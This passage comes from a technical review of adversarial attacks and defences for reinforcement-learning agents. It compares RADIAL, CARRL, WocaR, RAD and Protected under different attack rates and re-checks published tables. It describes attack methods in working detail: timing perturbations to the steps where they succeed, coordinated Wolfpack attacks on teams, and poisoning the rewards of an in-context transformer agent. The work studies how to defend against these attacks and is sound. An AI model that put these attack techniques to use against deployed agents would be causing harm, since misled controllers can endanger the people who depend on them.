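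Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole, Mountain Car, the Atari game Freeway and a one-point version of Pong that usually lasts about 100 steps. In Cartpole and one-point Pong, the certified return of the smoothed policies was higher than the measured return of undefended policies under attack. The smoothed policies' measured return under attack was also much higher than their certified return, either because the bound was loose or because the attack was weak.

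The method failed on a full game of Pong because the certificate must hold for every possible game, including those in which one early perturbation affects all later rewards. In Pong, losing one point has little effect on the next. If a perturbation of size b is enough to make the victim lose one point, losing all 21 would take a total perturbation of about b√21, or 4.6b, but the bound must allow for b being enough to lose them all. The recursion of Mannor and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because it uses the task's actual rewards and transitions.

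Later work has improved the certificates. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains tighter bounds for larger perturbation totals, especially in Freeway. It also certifies Cartpole policies under an ℓ0 limit on changes to their actions. An ℓ0 limit counts changes regardless of their size, which makes this the closest of these certificates to an attack budget. The paper reports that more noise improves robustness, but that too much lowers the return. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to increase the perturbation total they can be certified against.

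### Stability under repeated jamming

A cap on the total number of attacks makes sense for an episode that ends, but a machine that runs for years may face any number of attacks. De Persis and Tesi limit the rate of attacks instead. In their model, a controller reads the state of a machine over a network and sends back commands, and the machine keeps following the last command until a new one arrives. A jammer can block both the readings and the commands at the same time.

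In any period of length L, the jammer may start at most η + L/g separate jams and block communication for at most κ + fL in total. In the long run, jams therefore start at least g apart on average and block communication for at most a fraction f of the time. The constants η and κ allow bursts that exceed these long-run limits. De Persis and Tesi assume nothing about the jammer's strategy or knowledge. They argue that a malicious jammer has no reason to follow a probability distribution, so a model of random message losses would be hard to justify.

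They prove that the machine remains stable if

f + w/g < ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂),

where w is the longest wait between attempts to transmit during a jam. The proof follows a measure of how far the machine is from its target. This measure shrinks at a rate of at least ω₁ while communication works and grows at a rate of at most ω₂ while it doesn't. If communication fails for a share x of the time, the measure shrinks overall when ω₁(1 − x) is greater than ω₂x, which means that x must be below ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂). The share x can be larger than f, because after each jam the machine may have to wait up to w for the next attempt.

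Even a jam that lasts only an instant can block a message and leave the machine without a new command until the next attempt, so the theorem limits the number of jams as well as their duration. An earlier version, *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2013), has a simpler theorem that limits only the total jamming time, because it assumes that the controller can transmit as soon as a jam ends.

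The guarantee requires the machine to follow known linear equations and to have a controller that would stabilise it if there were no jamming. Unlike the controller in *Optimal control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions*, this one doesn't have to be the best reply to the jammer. *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017) uses the same limits on the frequency and duration of jamming, and points out that no controller can succeed if jamming is unlimited.

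The guaranteed tolerance can be low. For an unstable machine with two state variables, the theorem guarantees stability only if the jammer blocks no more than about 3% of transmissions. Transmitting at least every 0.046 seconds instead of every 0.10 raises this limit to about 5.5%, and a different controller raises it to almost 10%. In a simulation with that second controller, the machine remained stable although the jammer blocked communication about 42% of the time. De Persis and Tesi conclude that their bound is conservative. But the jamming in this simulation was random, so a jammer that blocked communication for the same share of the time but timed its attacks well might still make the machine unstable.

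The limits on bursts also matter. A jammer allowed to block 20% of transmissions might block up to two in every ten or up to 20 in every 100. Both satisfy the theorem's condition, but the second allows 20 losses in a row, which De Persis and Tesi note can cause larger overshoots. In their two-variable example, increasing κ by one second multiplies the bound on the machine's deviation by about 2,500. The real deviation may be far smaller. But stability only means that the machine stays within some bound and returns to its target if nothing else disturbs it, so a car could be stable in this sense and still leave the road on the way.

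## Does limiting attack frequency change which defence looks best?

Most defences for neural-network policies come without a useful guarantee, so researchers compare them by experiment. They attack several trained policies, usually at every step, and rank them by the return that remains. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one popular family of defences makes successful attacks rare but leaves each one very damaging. If so, the ranking could depend on how often the adversary attacks.

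### Three families of defence

Regularisation adds a term to the training loss that keeps the policy's actions stable when its observations change slightly. A leading example is RADIAL, from Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. For a DQN player, RADIAL computes a range for each action's rating that covers every observation within ε. If the lowest possible rating of the chosen action a is above the highest possible rating of every other action, no permitted perturbation can change the choice. For each action y with a lower rating than a, the loss includes the penalty

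[Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)] × max(0, highest rating of y − lowest rating of a + margin),

where the margin is half of Q(s, a) − Q(s, y). Suppose "up" has a rating of 10 that could fall to 8, and "down" has a rating of 4 that could rise to 7. The ranges don't overlap, but the gap of 1 is smaller than the margin of 3, so the penalty is 6 × (7 − 8 + 3) = 12. Two equally good actions incur no penalty, because confusing them does no harm.

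Worst-case methods choose actions by the worst outcome an adversary could cause. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) presents CARRL, which does this while the policy is running, without changing its training. CARRL assumes that the true state could be anywhere within ε of the observation, computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's rating over all those states, and takes the action with the highest bound. A vehicle near a pedestrian therefore acts as if the pedestrian might be in the worst nearby position. In the paper's simulation, assuming a larger ε reduced collisions under both noise and attacks. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the assumed ε doesn't have to match the adversary's, and that setting it to zero restores the ordinary policy.

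WocaR, from Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, uses the worst case during training. It learns a second value for each action,

Q_worst(s, a) = E[r + γ min Q_worst(s′, a′)],

where the minimum covers every action a′ that a permitted perturbation could induce in the next state. The policy then learns to do well on both this value and the ordinary one. Liang and colleagues give the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Without attacks both routes earn the same return. Regularisation makes a wrong step near the bomb less likely, while WocaR also has a reason to take the other route.

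Belaire and colleagues' own methods, called RAD, minimise regret, which here means the shortfall from the clean return. Exact regret is too hard to optimise, so they use an approximation based on immediate rewards:

δ(z) = R(z, a) − min R(s, a) + γ E[δ(z′)],

where z is the observation, a is the policy's action and the minimum covers all states s within ε of z. The difference between the first two terms is the reward the agent could lose at this step if the observation were false. RAD-DRN learns to minimise δ in the way that DQN maximises return, and RAD-PPO does the same with PPO. RAD-CHT also trains against a series of increasingly capable adversaries.

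The approximation leaves out dangers in places that the agent would reach only under attack, because z′ follows from z by the environment's ordinary rules. For the robot on the narrow bridge, δ could be zero even though two wrong steps would make it fall.

None of these methods tracks an attack budget. CARRL treats every observation as possibly perturbed, WocaR takes the minimum at every future step, and RAD adds up a possible loss at every step. All were built for an adversary that never runs out of attacks, and some lose a good deal of clean return as a result. In the Atari game BankHeist, Belaire and colleagues measured a clean score of 849 for CARRL and 1,349 for RADIAL.

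### How often attacks succeed and what each success costs

For a victim that always takes its highest-rated action, an attack that fails to change the action costs nothing. Without discounting, the clean-advantage identity then becomes

lost return = attempts × share that change the action × average cost of a changed action.

Regularisation mainly reduces the success rate, while RAD aims to reduce the cost of each success, and WocaR aims to reduce both.

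A policy can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a RADIAL version of A3C for Pong and could prove its action stable at only 75.5% of steps. They then forced it to take the lowest-rated action that their bounds couldn't rule out at each step, and it still scored a perfect 21, so the unstable actions evidently didn't affect the score.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also shows that an attack can change fewer actions yet lower the score more. It compares attacks on a single defended player in Freeway, a road-crossing game. Rotating the image by one degree changed 26.9% of the player's actions and resulted in a score of 27.2. The paper's own attack, SHIFT-O, changed 22.8% of actions and reduced the score to 21.8.

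If the loss from a successful attack were constant and all policies had the same clean return, the number of attacks wouldn't affect the ranking. The ranking can change when these conditions don't hold. A policy with a higher clean return but a larger loss per attack does better than the alternative when attacks are rare and worse when they are common.

Recovery can also change how defences rank. Suppose an attack changes the action of one bridge robot with probability 5% and that of an otherwise identical robot with probability 60%. If every attack is followed by a step without one, neither robot falls. If two attacks come in a row, the first robot falls with probability 0.25% and the second with probability 36%. Regularisation would therefore look essential under an attack on every step but show no benefit under an attack on every second step.

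The order can change in the opposite direction when a failure ends the episode. Suppose two cars would each earn 20 points without attacks. Each attack at the start of the episode has a 5% chance of making the first car crash, which loses all 20 points. The second car changes its action in 60% of attacks and loses 1 point each time. After ten attacks, the first car's expected return is about 12.0 and the second's is 14. After 30, the first car's is about 4.3 and the second's is only 2, because further attacks can't reduce the first car's return once it has crashed.

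The success rate also depends on when the adversary attacks. If a perturbation can change a policy's action at only 5% of steps, attacks at random steps succeed about 5% of the time. But an adversary with a copy of the network can test each perturbation before using it and attack only at the steps where it works. In a 100-step episode with five such steps, a budget of five attacks covers them all. A low success rate for badly timed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a policy is robust to an adversary with a small budget.

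### What Belaire and colleagues measured

Belaire and colleagues ran experiments on four driving tasks, four Atari games and three simulated robots. In the driving tasks, the policy observes the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles, and the learned adversary shifts the apparent position of one of them. They trained a separate adversary against each policy. They also attacked the policies with projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds a perturbation in several small gradient steps.

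The results for the multi-lane highway task were as follows.

| Policy | No attack | Learned attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, undefended | 24.91 | 3.68 | 15.71 |
| RADIAL | 28.55 | 2.42 | 14.97 |
| CARRL | 24.40 | 4.86 | 12.43 |
| WocaR | 21.49 | 6.15 | 6.19 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.85 | 22.65 | 18.80 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.01 | 20.59 | 20.02 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.83 | 21.10 | 21.48 |

Belaire and colleagues' main driving and Atari results come from an adversary limited to a fixed schedule. According to the paper's appendix, the adversary could perturb every step during training, but only every second step in the driving tests and every fifth in the Atari tests. They did this to avoid too many critical failures, which they considered unhelpful for comparing the methods. The results therefore don't show how the same policies would rank under attack at every step.

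The highway results imply that the better defence changes with attack frequency. RADIAL leads RAD-PPO by 7.5 points without attacks and trails it by 18 under the learned attack. If damage grew in proportion to the number of attacks, the two would be level at about 29% of the tested frequency, or an attack on roughly one step in seven. This estimate is rough because damage seldom grows so evenly.

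RAD wasn't the best everywhere. On the roundabout, CARRL kept its clean score of 9.75 under the learned attack, while the best RAD method scored 9.33. At the intersection, RAD-CHT's score barely fell under attack, but it was only 4.52 without one, when most of the other policies scored 9 or more. In Pong, RADIAL scored 21 under PGD and RAD-DRN scored only 14. Belaire and colleagues attribute RAD-DRN's weakness there to the rewards, which are sparse and often the same whatever the agent does.

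They also varied the intensity of two timed attacks, Lin and colleagues' preference-gap rule and Sun and colleagues' planner. They report that the regret-based policies did best in all domains, while regularised policies failed increasingly as the attacks became stronger or more frequent. CARRL kept some of its robustness. This agrees with the argument about damaging successes, but the results appear only as curves, and for the planner they varied the size of the perturbation instead of the number of attacks.

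### Does the highway table add up?

The most direct evidence for the argument is a small table from the preference-gap attack on the highway task. The last two columns here are calculated from the others, assuming a clean score of 22, roughly what the caption gives for all five methods.

| Policy | Attempts | Success rate | Score | Implied successes | Implied loss per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
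| RADIAL | 6 | 5% | 4.16 | 0.3 | 59 |
| WocaR | 6 | 12% | 6.63 | 0.7 | 21 |
| RAD-DRN | 6 | 40% | 9.9 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| RAD-PPO | 7 | 10% | 18 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| RAD-CHT | 8 | 60% | 20.1 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

RADIAL has the lowest success rate and the lowest score in the table, while RAD-CHT has the highest of both. At face value, this strongly supports Belaire and colleagues, but RADIAL would have to lose about 59 points per successful attack, which is far more than its clean score.

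The success rates can't describe single episodes, because 5% of six attempts isn't a whole number. If they are averages over many episodes, attacks on RADIAL succeeded 0.3 times per episode, so at least 70% of its episodes had no successful attack. Those episodes should have scored about 22, the same as without an attack. They alone would contribute 15.4 to the average, but the average in the table is 4.16, so the remaining episodes would have to average about −37.

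It is unclear whether scores can fall that low. The undefended DQN scored 3.68 ± 35.41 under the learned attack. If every score lay between 0 and 30, a mean of 3.68 would limit the standard deviation to about 10. So either some scores were far outside that range or the ± figure isn't a standard deviation. RADIAL scored 2.42 ± 1.3 under the same attack, which doesn't look like the result of mixing scores of 22 and −37.

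The calculation would also be invalid if Belaire and colleagues averaged per-episode success rates, because episodes with more attempts might have had more successes. The caption describes the data only as "an example set". The clean scores are uncertain too. The main results give RADIAL 28.55 instead of 22, which would raise its implied loss per success to 81. The table is best read as an illustration of how success rate and return can diverge, not as a measurement of the loss per success.

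### The follow-up study

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) revises the RAD approximation, which assumes the worst possible true state at every step. The new version estimates how likely each nearby state is, given that an adversary may have chosen the observation, and uses the average reward over those states. One variant, A3B, gives a state little weight if the adversary could have shown the victim a much more damaging observation from there. Training also maximises the ordinary return, which discourages overcautious policies.

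A3B scored 23.8 on the highway without attacks, and 23.2 and 22.6 under two attacks. It also did well against PA-AD, a stronger adversary that learns by reinforcement learning how to steer the victim. The return under PA-AD on four simulated robots was:

| Policy | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 3,441 | 3,703 | 2,288 | 2,567 |
| WocaR | 4,148 | 3,895 | 2,387 | 2,779 |
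| RAD | 4,233 | 3,864 | 2,403 | 2,756 |
| A3B | 4,478 | 4,931 | 2,580 | 3,205 |

Against the stronger attack, the regret-based defence RAD scores within about 2% of WocaR on every robot. Against MAD, a weaker attack that looks for the largest immediate change in the victim's action, RAD led WocaR by 2,783 to 1,510 on Hopper. Most of RAD's apparent advantage on Hopper disappeared when the adversary improved, even though it could attack no more often.

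Some of the other comparisons are less reliable. The follow-up repeats many of the earlier paper's scores but describes the attack differently. For example, RADIAL's 2.42 and WocaR's 6.15 on the highway are listed under the learned adversary in the first paper and under MAD in the second. The PGD scores are also the same, although the stated ε is 3/255 in one paper and 0.1 in the other. If A3B faced a different attack from the older methods, their scores aren't directly comparable. The follow-up does say that it took its scores for another defence, CAR-DQN, from that method's own publication, and that they were measured at a much smaller ε of 0.02.

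The appendix again includes timed attacks of increasing strength and reports that the new methods hold up better than the others. A stronger planner searches more possible futures, and a stronger preference-gap attack has a larger perturbation budget. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham left out Protected, a defence that adapts over many episodes, because they saw no fair way to test it against adversaries that learn to attack a fixed policy.

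### A comparison at two attack rates

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* answers the question more directly because it tests the same policies at two attack rates. Its attack, SHIFT-O, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace the victim's observation with a realistic but false one. The attack isn't limited by ε. The victims include an undefended DQN player; SA-DQN, the regularised player of Zhang, Chen and colleagues; and two defences, DP-DQN and DMBP, that use diffusion models to reconstruct the true observation.

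| Victim | Doom, every step | Doom, 25% of steps | Freeway, every step | Freeway, 25% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −354 | 55 | 1.2 | 19.6 |
| SA-DQN | −375 | 62 | 19.4 | 27.6 |
| WocaR | −300 | −38 | 20.2 | 26.8 |
| CAR-DQN | −335 | 61 | 10.2 | 20.8 |
| DP-DQN | −116 | 64 | 21.8 | 28.0 |
| DMBP | −185 | 65 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

In Doom, a shooting game, WocaR falls from third place to last when the attacks become less frequent, and SA-DQN rises from last to third. However, WocaR's score of −38 has a standard deviation of 202 over only ten runs, so it probably did well in most runs and failed badly in a few. The gap between its score and the undefended player's is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. In Freeway, where the results vary much less, only SA-DQN and WocaR swap places.

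Testing at more than one attack rate also helps because a limited attack can reveal differences between defences that all fail under a stronger one. In Pong, five of the six players scored between −20.6 and −21 when attacked at every step. At 25% of steps, DP-DQN improved to −9.2, while the undefended player stayed at −20.8.

The meaning of "25% of steps" also depends on the attack. Between attacks, SHIFT-O shows the victim the true observation, while a second version, SHIFT-I, keeps showing false ones so that the sequence stays consistent. At the lower rate, the undefended Freeway player scored only 6.2 against SHIFT-I, compared with 12.2 against SHIFT-O.

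### What a fair comparison needs

All victims should face the same ε and the same cap on attacks. A fixed threshold on the victim's own confidence leads to different attack rates for different victims, as happened with the DQN and A3C players in earlier tests. RAD-DRN rates actions by regret instead of return, so the same threshold means something different for it. In Belaire and colleagues' table, the number of attempts ranges from six to eight.

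SHIFT solves part of the problem by ranking steps within each episode. It attacks when the difference between the victim's highest and lowest action ratings is among the largest 25% so far, provided it hasn't already attacked more than 25% of the steps. Every victim then faces the same maximum attack rate, whatever the scale of its ratings.

Attacking every victim at the same rate still doesn't make the timing equally effective against each one. WocaR's training puts extra weight on stability in states where this same difference is large, so the rule attacks when a WocaR policy should be hardest to mislead. An adversary that attacked at other times might do more damage. The experimenter therefore needs to optimise the timing separately for each victim, for example by training an adversary that observes its remaining budget.

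A defence shouldn't get credit for surviving a weak attack. In BankHeist, Liang and colleagues measured nearly equal scores for RADIAL (1,176) and WocaR (1,214) under PGD, but under PA-AD the scores were 508 and 754. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that existing defences in Pong could resist the preference-gap attack but not the paper's own attack, which uses information about earlier steps.

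One remedy is to strengthen the attack until it stops improving. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) did this for short bursts of attacks on robot policies. An undefended policy succeeded in 78% of trials when the attack used 50 gradient steps per perturbation and in 56% when it used 200. Using 500 steps did no further damage. Learned attacks also depend on their training settings, so *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each defence in each environment against 2,328 trained adversaries, where earlier studies used between 30 and 216. It also gives every defence the same network and amount of training.

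The comparison should also include clean return. In BankHeist, CARRL lost only 2% of its score under Belaire and colleagues' learned attack and RADIAL lost 26%, so a ranking by percentage lost would favour CARRL. RADIAL still scored higher under the attack, 997 to 830, because its clean return was so much higher.

The most informative result is a curve for each defence showing return against attack rate, starting from no attacks. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) includes attack frequency as a test setting, but its example tests only PPO, with attacks every 50 and every 100 steps. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues suggest using such tests to find the lowest frequency that destabilises an agent. That frequency is a useful summary of one curve, but it doesn't show where two curves cross. An engineer who expects attacks on at most 5% of steps can use the full curves to choose the defence that does best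 in that range, even if another would do better under constant attack.

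## Does it help to train or adapt for intermittent attacks?

A policy that prepares for an attack at every step can give up return when attacks are rare, as the delivery robot does if it always takes the safe route. The exact policy for a capped adversary avoids much of this loss, but computing it requires a model of the environment, and the policy must observe each attack. Researchers have instead tried training policies under occasional attacks or letting them adapt to the attacks they encounter during deployment.

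### Training under random attacks

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked DQN players that were still learning Breakout and Pong. The adversary perturbed each observation with probability p, using the fast gradient sign method with an ε of 0.004. The attacks began when the players were close to their best performance. With p at 0.2 or 0.4, the scores fell to a minimum and then recovered. With p at 0.8 or 1, the scores didn't recover before the experiment ended.

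Once the attacks stopped, the players that had recovered while training under occasional attacks did almost as well in these games as players that had never been attacked. The players trained at the two higher attack rates did badly even without attacks.

DQN learns from random batches of stored experience, and Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the store contains enough perturbed observations for the batches to represent them. This could explain why the scores start to recover, but not why the players failed to recover at attack rates of 0.8 and 1, since a higher rate would fill the store with perturbed observations sooner. Perhaps the players saw too few true images at those rates to learn which actions worked.

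Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, built random attacks into the definition of the problem. At each step, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. The best policy against this adversary satisfies

V(s) = (1 − α) max_a Q(s, a) + α min_a Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]. The agent still takes its highest-rated action, but the ratings now allow for later attacks. Since each opening for the adversary is independent of the last, the agent doesn't need to count past attacks.

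The probability α determines how cautious the policy is. Suppose a robot can take a long route worth 8 or a short route worth 10, but the short route has one step beside a drop, where a wrong action loses 20. The short route is worth 10 − 20α on average, so the robot should take it only if α is below 0.1.

For larger problems, Tessler and colleagues trained two neural networks together, one for the agent and one for the adversary. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 on Hopper, and tested the policies on robots with different masses and no adversary. Values between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best. They then trained policies with α = 0.1 on other simulated robots, and tested them by replacing some actions with random ones. In most tasks these policies beat ordinary DDPG, both with and without the random actions.

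DDPG had not found the best policy for the setting without attacks, since the policies trained with an adversary earned a higher return when nobody attacked. The adversary seems to have helped partly by making the agent explore. Policies trained with the adversary beat DDPG even without the random noise that such algorithms usually add for exploration, and the improvement depended on letting the adversary act during training. The tests with random actions don't show how the policies would do against an adversary that chose its actions to do harm.

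The method did worse than ordinary training on the inverted pendulum. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for Hopper may not suit other tasks, or that a strong adversary stops the agent from learning to balance the pole at all.

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives a learning algorithm for this model whose data needs grow no faster than the theoretical minimum. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) applies a similar limit to two-agent tasks, where an attacker controls the victim's counterpart with a fixed probability at each step. It finds that the attacker can do significant damage only if this probability is high enough.

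### Training teams against a capped adversary

Random openings limit the number of attacks only on average. ROMANCE, a training method for cooperative teams by Yuan and colleagues (2023), gives the adversary a hard cap. As described in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the adversary observes the state, the actions the agents are about to take and how many attacks it has left. It attacks by making one agent take the action with the lowest value by that agent's own estimate. Against any fixed adversary of this kind, the team faces an ordinary cooperative learning problem, so Yuan and colleagues could guarantee that training converges to the best team policy.

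A team that trains against a single adversary may learn to counter only that one, so ROMANCE evolves a varied group of adversaries. According to *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ROMANCE rewards these adversaries for lowering the team's return and for behaving differently from one another.

The agents don't observe the remaining budget, so they face the same difficulty as a delivery robot that can't tell whether the attack has happened.

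Lee and colleagues argue that attacks on one agent at a time are too easy to counter, because the other agents learn to help. In the combat game StarCraft II, for example, teammates may heal the attacked agent or move to guard it. Lee and colleagues' Wolfpack attack first targets one agent, chosen at random, and then the teammates most likely to respond. It finds these teammates by calculating how much each agent's preferences would change after the first attack. As on the narrow bridge, the first attack sets up the later ones.

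To choose when to attack, the adversary uses a learned model to predict the next 20 steps. It estimates how much each possible starting time would reduce the team's value over the whole sequence of attacks, and is most likely to start when attacking now would cause the largest estimated reduction. Each of the W waves consists of one initial attack step and n more, so the attack budget is D = W(n + 1).

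This budget counts the steps on which an attack occurs, not the number of actions changed. A wave that hits one agent for one step and then two teammates for three steps uses four attacks but can change seven actions. With the same budget, an adversary that hits one agent at a time could change only four. Some of Wolfpack's extra damage at a given budget may therefore come from attacking more agents rather than from how it chooses them.

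Lee and colleagues also developed a defence called WALL, which trains teams against Wolfpack. They report that teams trained with earlier methods were highly vulnerable to Wolfpack, while teams trained with WALL were significantly more robust and also performed well against many other attacks.

### Switching policies between episodes

Training under intermittent attacks requires a guess about how often they will come. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, instead let the victim learn from its results in use. Their defence, Protected, holds several policies and chooses one at the start of each episode. Over T episodes, Liu and colleagues measure its regret against the best single policy in hindsight:

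regret = max_π Σ_t [ J(π, ν_t) − J(π_t, ν_t) ],

where J is the expected return, π_t is the victim's policy in episode t and ν_t is the adversary's. RAD's regret uses the clean return as its comparison instead.

Low regret of this kind would give nearly the best possible average return whether attacks were strong, weak or absent. But Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always achieve it in a reasonable number of episodes. Their proof uses a task like a combination lock. At each of H steps the victim chooses between two actions, one of which moves it permanently to a bad state. It earns 1 at the end if it made no mistakes and 0 otherwise. The adversary shows it the same meaningless observation at every step, so a victim that doesn't already know the right sequence has to find it among 2^H possibilities. With 20 steps there are about a million sequences, and each episode tests only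 one.

This adversary attacks at every step. If it could hide only the same five steps in each episode, the victim would have at most 32 combinations of actions to try for those steps, and could learn what to do at the others by seeing where its actions led. The result therefore doesn't rule out low regret when the attack budget is small. Liu and colleagues add that the result may also fail to hold if perturbations are small and similar states have similar rewards and transitions.

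Protected compares the victim only with the best policy in a small set. The victim then faces a bandit problem, like a player learning which of several slot machines pays best. Protected uses a standard bandit algorithm, EXP3, which picks a policy at random according to a set of weights, observes the return, and raises the weights of policies that have done well. To avoid favouring the policies it tries most often, EXP3 divides each return by the probability of having chosen that policy, so a return of 100 from a policy with a 10% chance counts as 1,000.

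If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the average regret per episode, measured against the best single policy of any kind, is at most

2H √(n ln n / T) + gap,

where n is the number of policies in the set. The gap is the largest amount by which some policy outside the set could beat all those inside it against the same adversary. With five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is 0.2H, or 20% of the highest possible return. Reducing it to 5% would take about 12,900 episodes.

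A small set helps the victim learn faster, but it needs to include a good answer to every likely attack. A policy adds nothing if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every adversary. Liu and colleagues call such a policy dominated and search for non-dominated ones in four steps:

1. Train a first policy.
2. Look for an adversary against which a new policy could do much better than every policy already in the set.
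3. Train the new policy against that adversary, while adjusting the adversary to widen the difference.
4. Add the new policy to the set and repeat from step 2.

The adversary in this procedure exposes whatever situation the current set of policies handles worst. This may be a weak attack that the policies treat too cautiously, so the adversary isn't necessarily the strongest one.

Liu and colleagues prove that an exact version of this search can make the gap as small as desired with a finite set of policies. They also give an H-step task with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least 0.25. The highest possible return in that task is H, so over 100 steps a gap of 0.25 is only 0.25% of the highest return.

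### What the switching tests measured

Liu and colleagues tested a set of five policies on four simulated robots. The table compares Protected with WocaR, the strongest of the three older defences in most environments.

| Robot | WocaR, no attack | Protected, no attack | WocaR, PA-AD attack | Protected, PA-AD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
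| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

Protected did better than WocaR both without attacks and under PA-AD, the strongest attack tested. A better policy could therefore have improved both of WocaR's scores, so a tradeoff for robustness doesn't fully explain its lower score without attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the older methods often get stuck at policies much worse than the best. Over 21 training runs, the best WocaR policy for Ant scored 4,273 under PA-AD, close to Protected, but the typical one scored 3,164.

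Switching between policies added little by itself. When Liu and colleagues let EXP3 choose among the three older policies, the return on Ant under PA-AD was 3,246, only slightly above WocaR's. Most of Protected's advantage seems to come from having better policies to choose from.

They also tested intermittent attacks, again on Ant. In one series, the adversary alternated between PA-AD and no attack, with periods of 100 to 1,000 episodes. In the other, it switched with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 every 50 episodes, so the average phase lasted 250 episodes at 0.2 and about 63 at 0.8. Protected had a higher average return than two older defences in every test, and its lead grew as random switching became more frequent. The weights also shifted as the attacks started and stopped.

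These results appear only as curves, but the scores in the table allow a rough estimate. If half the episodes were under attack, WocaR would average 4,380 on Ant, and Protected would average about 5,040 if it always used the right policy. Since Protected scores higher both with and without attacks, it could win these tests without switching well. Comparing it with the best fixed policy from its own set would show how much the switching contributes.

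The attacks in these tests were intermittent only from one episode to the next. Protected can't change policy partway through an episode, so it can't respond after the first of three attacks in a single drive. It can only learn over many drives that another policy copes better with such attacks.

Learning can also be slow. Protected needed up to 800 episodes to identify the best policy against an unknown fixed adversary. That is feasible for a simulated robot, but not for a real car that could crash in hundreds of those episodes. Training also took about twice as long as for the older defences. Three policies were enough to beat those defences, though larger sets did better.

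### When the adversary falsifies the feedback

Protected needs to observe its true return after each episode. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies an adversary that falsifies rewards to mislead an agent that learns during use. The agent, DPT, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It chooses each action based on a record of its earlier actions and rewards in the task, without changing its parameters, so false rewards can harm it even after training.

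Sasnauskas and colleagues compared ordinary DPT with AT-DPT, a version trained together with adversaries that learned to mislead it. In the main test, the agent chose among five slot machines 500 times, and the adversary falsified the observed reward at a random 40% of steps. They measured performance there by regret, the total shortfall compared with always playing the best machine. They also used a 5 × 5 grid with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other.

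| Task | Agent | No attack | Attack trained against this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines, regret (lower is better) | DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| | AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| Grid, reward (higher is better) | DPT | 306.8 | 143.5 |
| | AT-DPT | 267.4 | 242.2 |

These figures let us estimate how common attacks must be before preparing for them raises average reward. On the slot machines, AT-DPT has the better average if more than about 4% of tasks are under attack. On the grid, where preparation lowers the clean reward by 13%, the threshold is about 29%. If only average performance matters, someone who expects attacks on one task in ten should therefore train for them on the slot machines but not on the grid.

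### Does preparation carry over to stronger attacks?

Unlike the delivery robot's plan for a single attack, learned policies don't depend on an exact cap, and some of their protection carries over to higher attack rates. Behzadan and Munir tested their Breakout and Pong players against an attack on every frame, and the players trained at a much lower attack rate were more robust than those trained without attacks. However, the test used the same gradient method and the same ε as the training, so the protection may not extend to other kinds of attack.

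Sasnauskas and colleagues kept the attack rate at 40% and varied the limit on how much the adversary could change the rewards. They trained AT-DPT with a limit of 1 and tested it with limits of 1, 3 and 5. The table shows regret relative to always playing the best slot machine.

| Size limit in the test | DPT, learned attack | AT-DPT, learned attack | DPT, random attack | AT-DPT, random attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
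| 1 | 31.6 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 28.5 | 34.1 | 38.5 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 34.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |

Against learned attacks, AT-DPT's regret barely changed when the limit tripled after training, while DPT's nearly doubled. A version of AT-DPT trained and tested with the higher limit of 3 did better, with a regret of 24.2.

The preparation didn't carry over to random changes in the rewards, under which AT-DPT had a higher average regret than DPT at every limit. With a limit of 5, AT-DPT's regret was 69.8, although the results varied enough that the difference from DPT could be due to chance. A regret of 69.8 is twice what AT-DPT had under the learned attack with the same limit, so the learned adversary was far from the strongest possible. AT-DPT's low regret under the learned attack is therefore weak evidence that it is robust to large reward changes.

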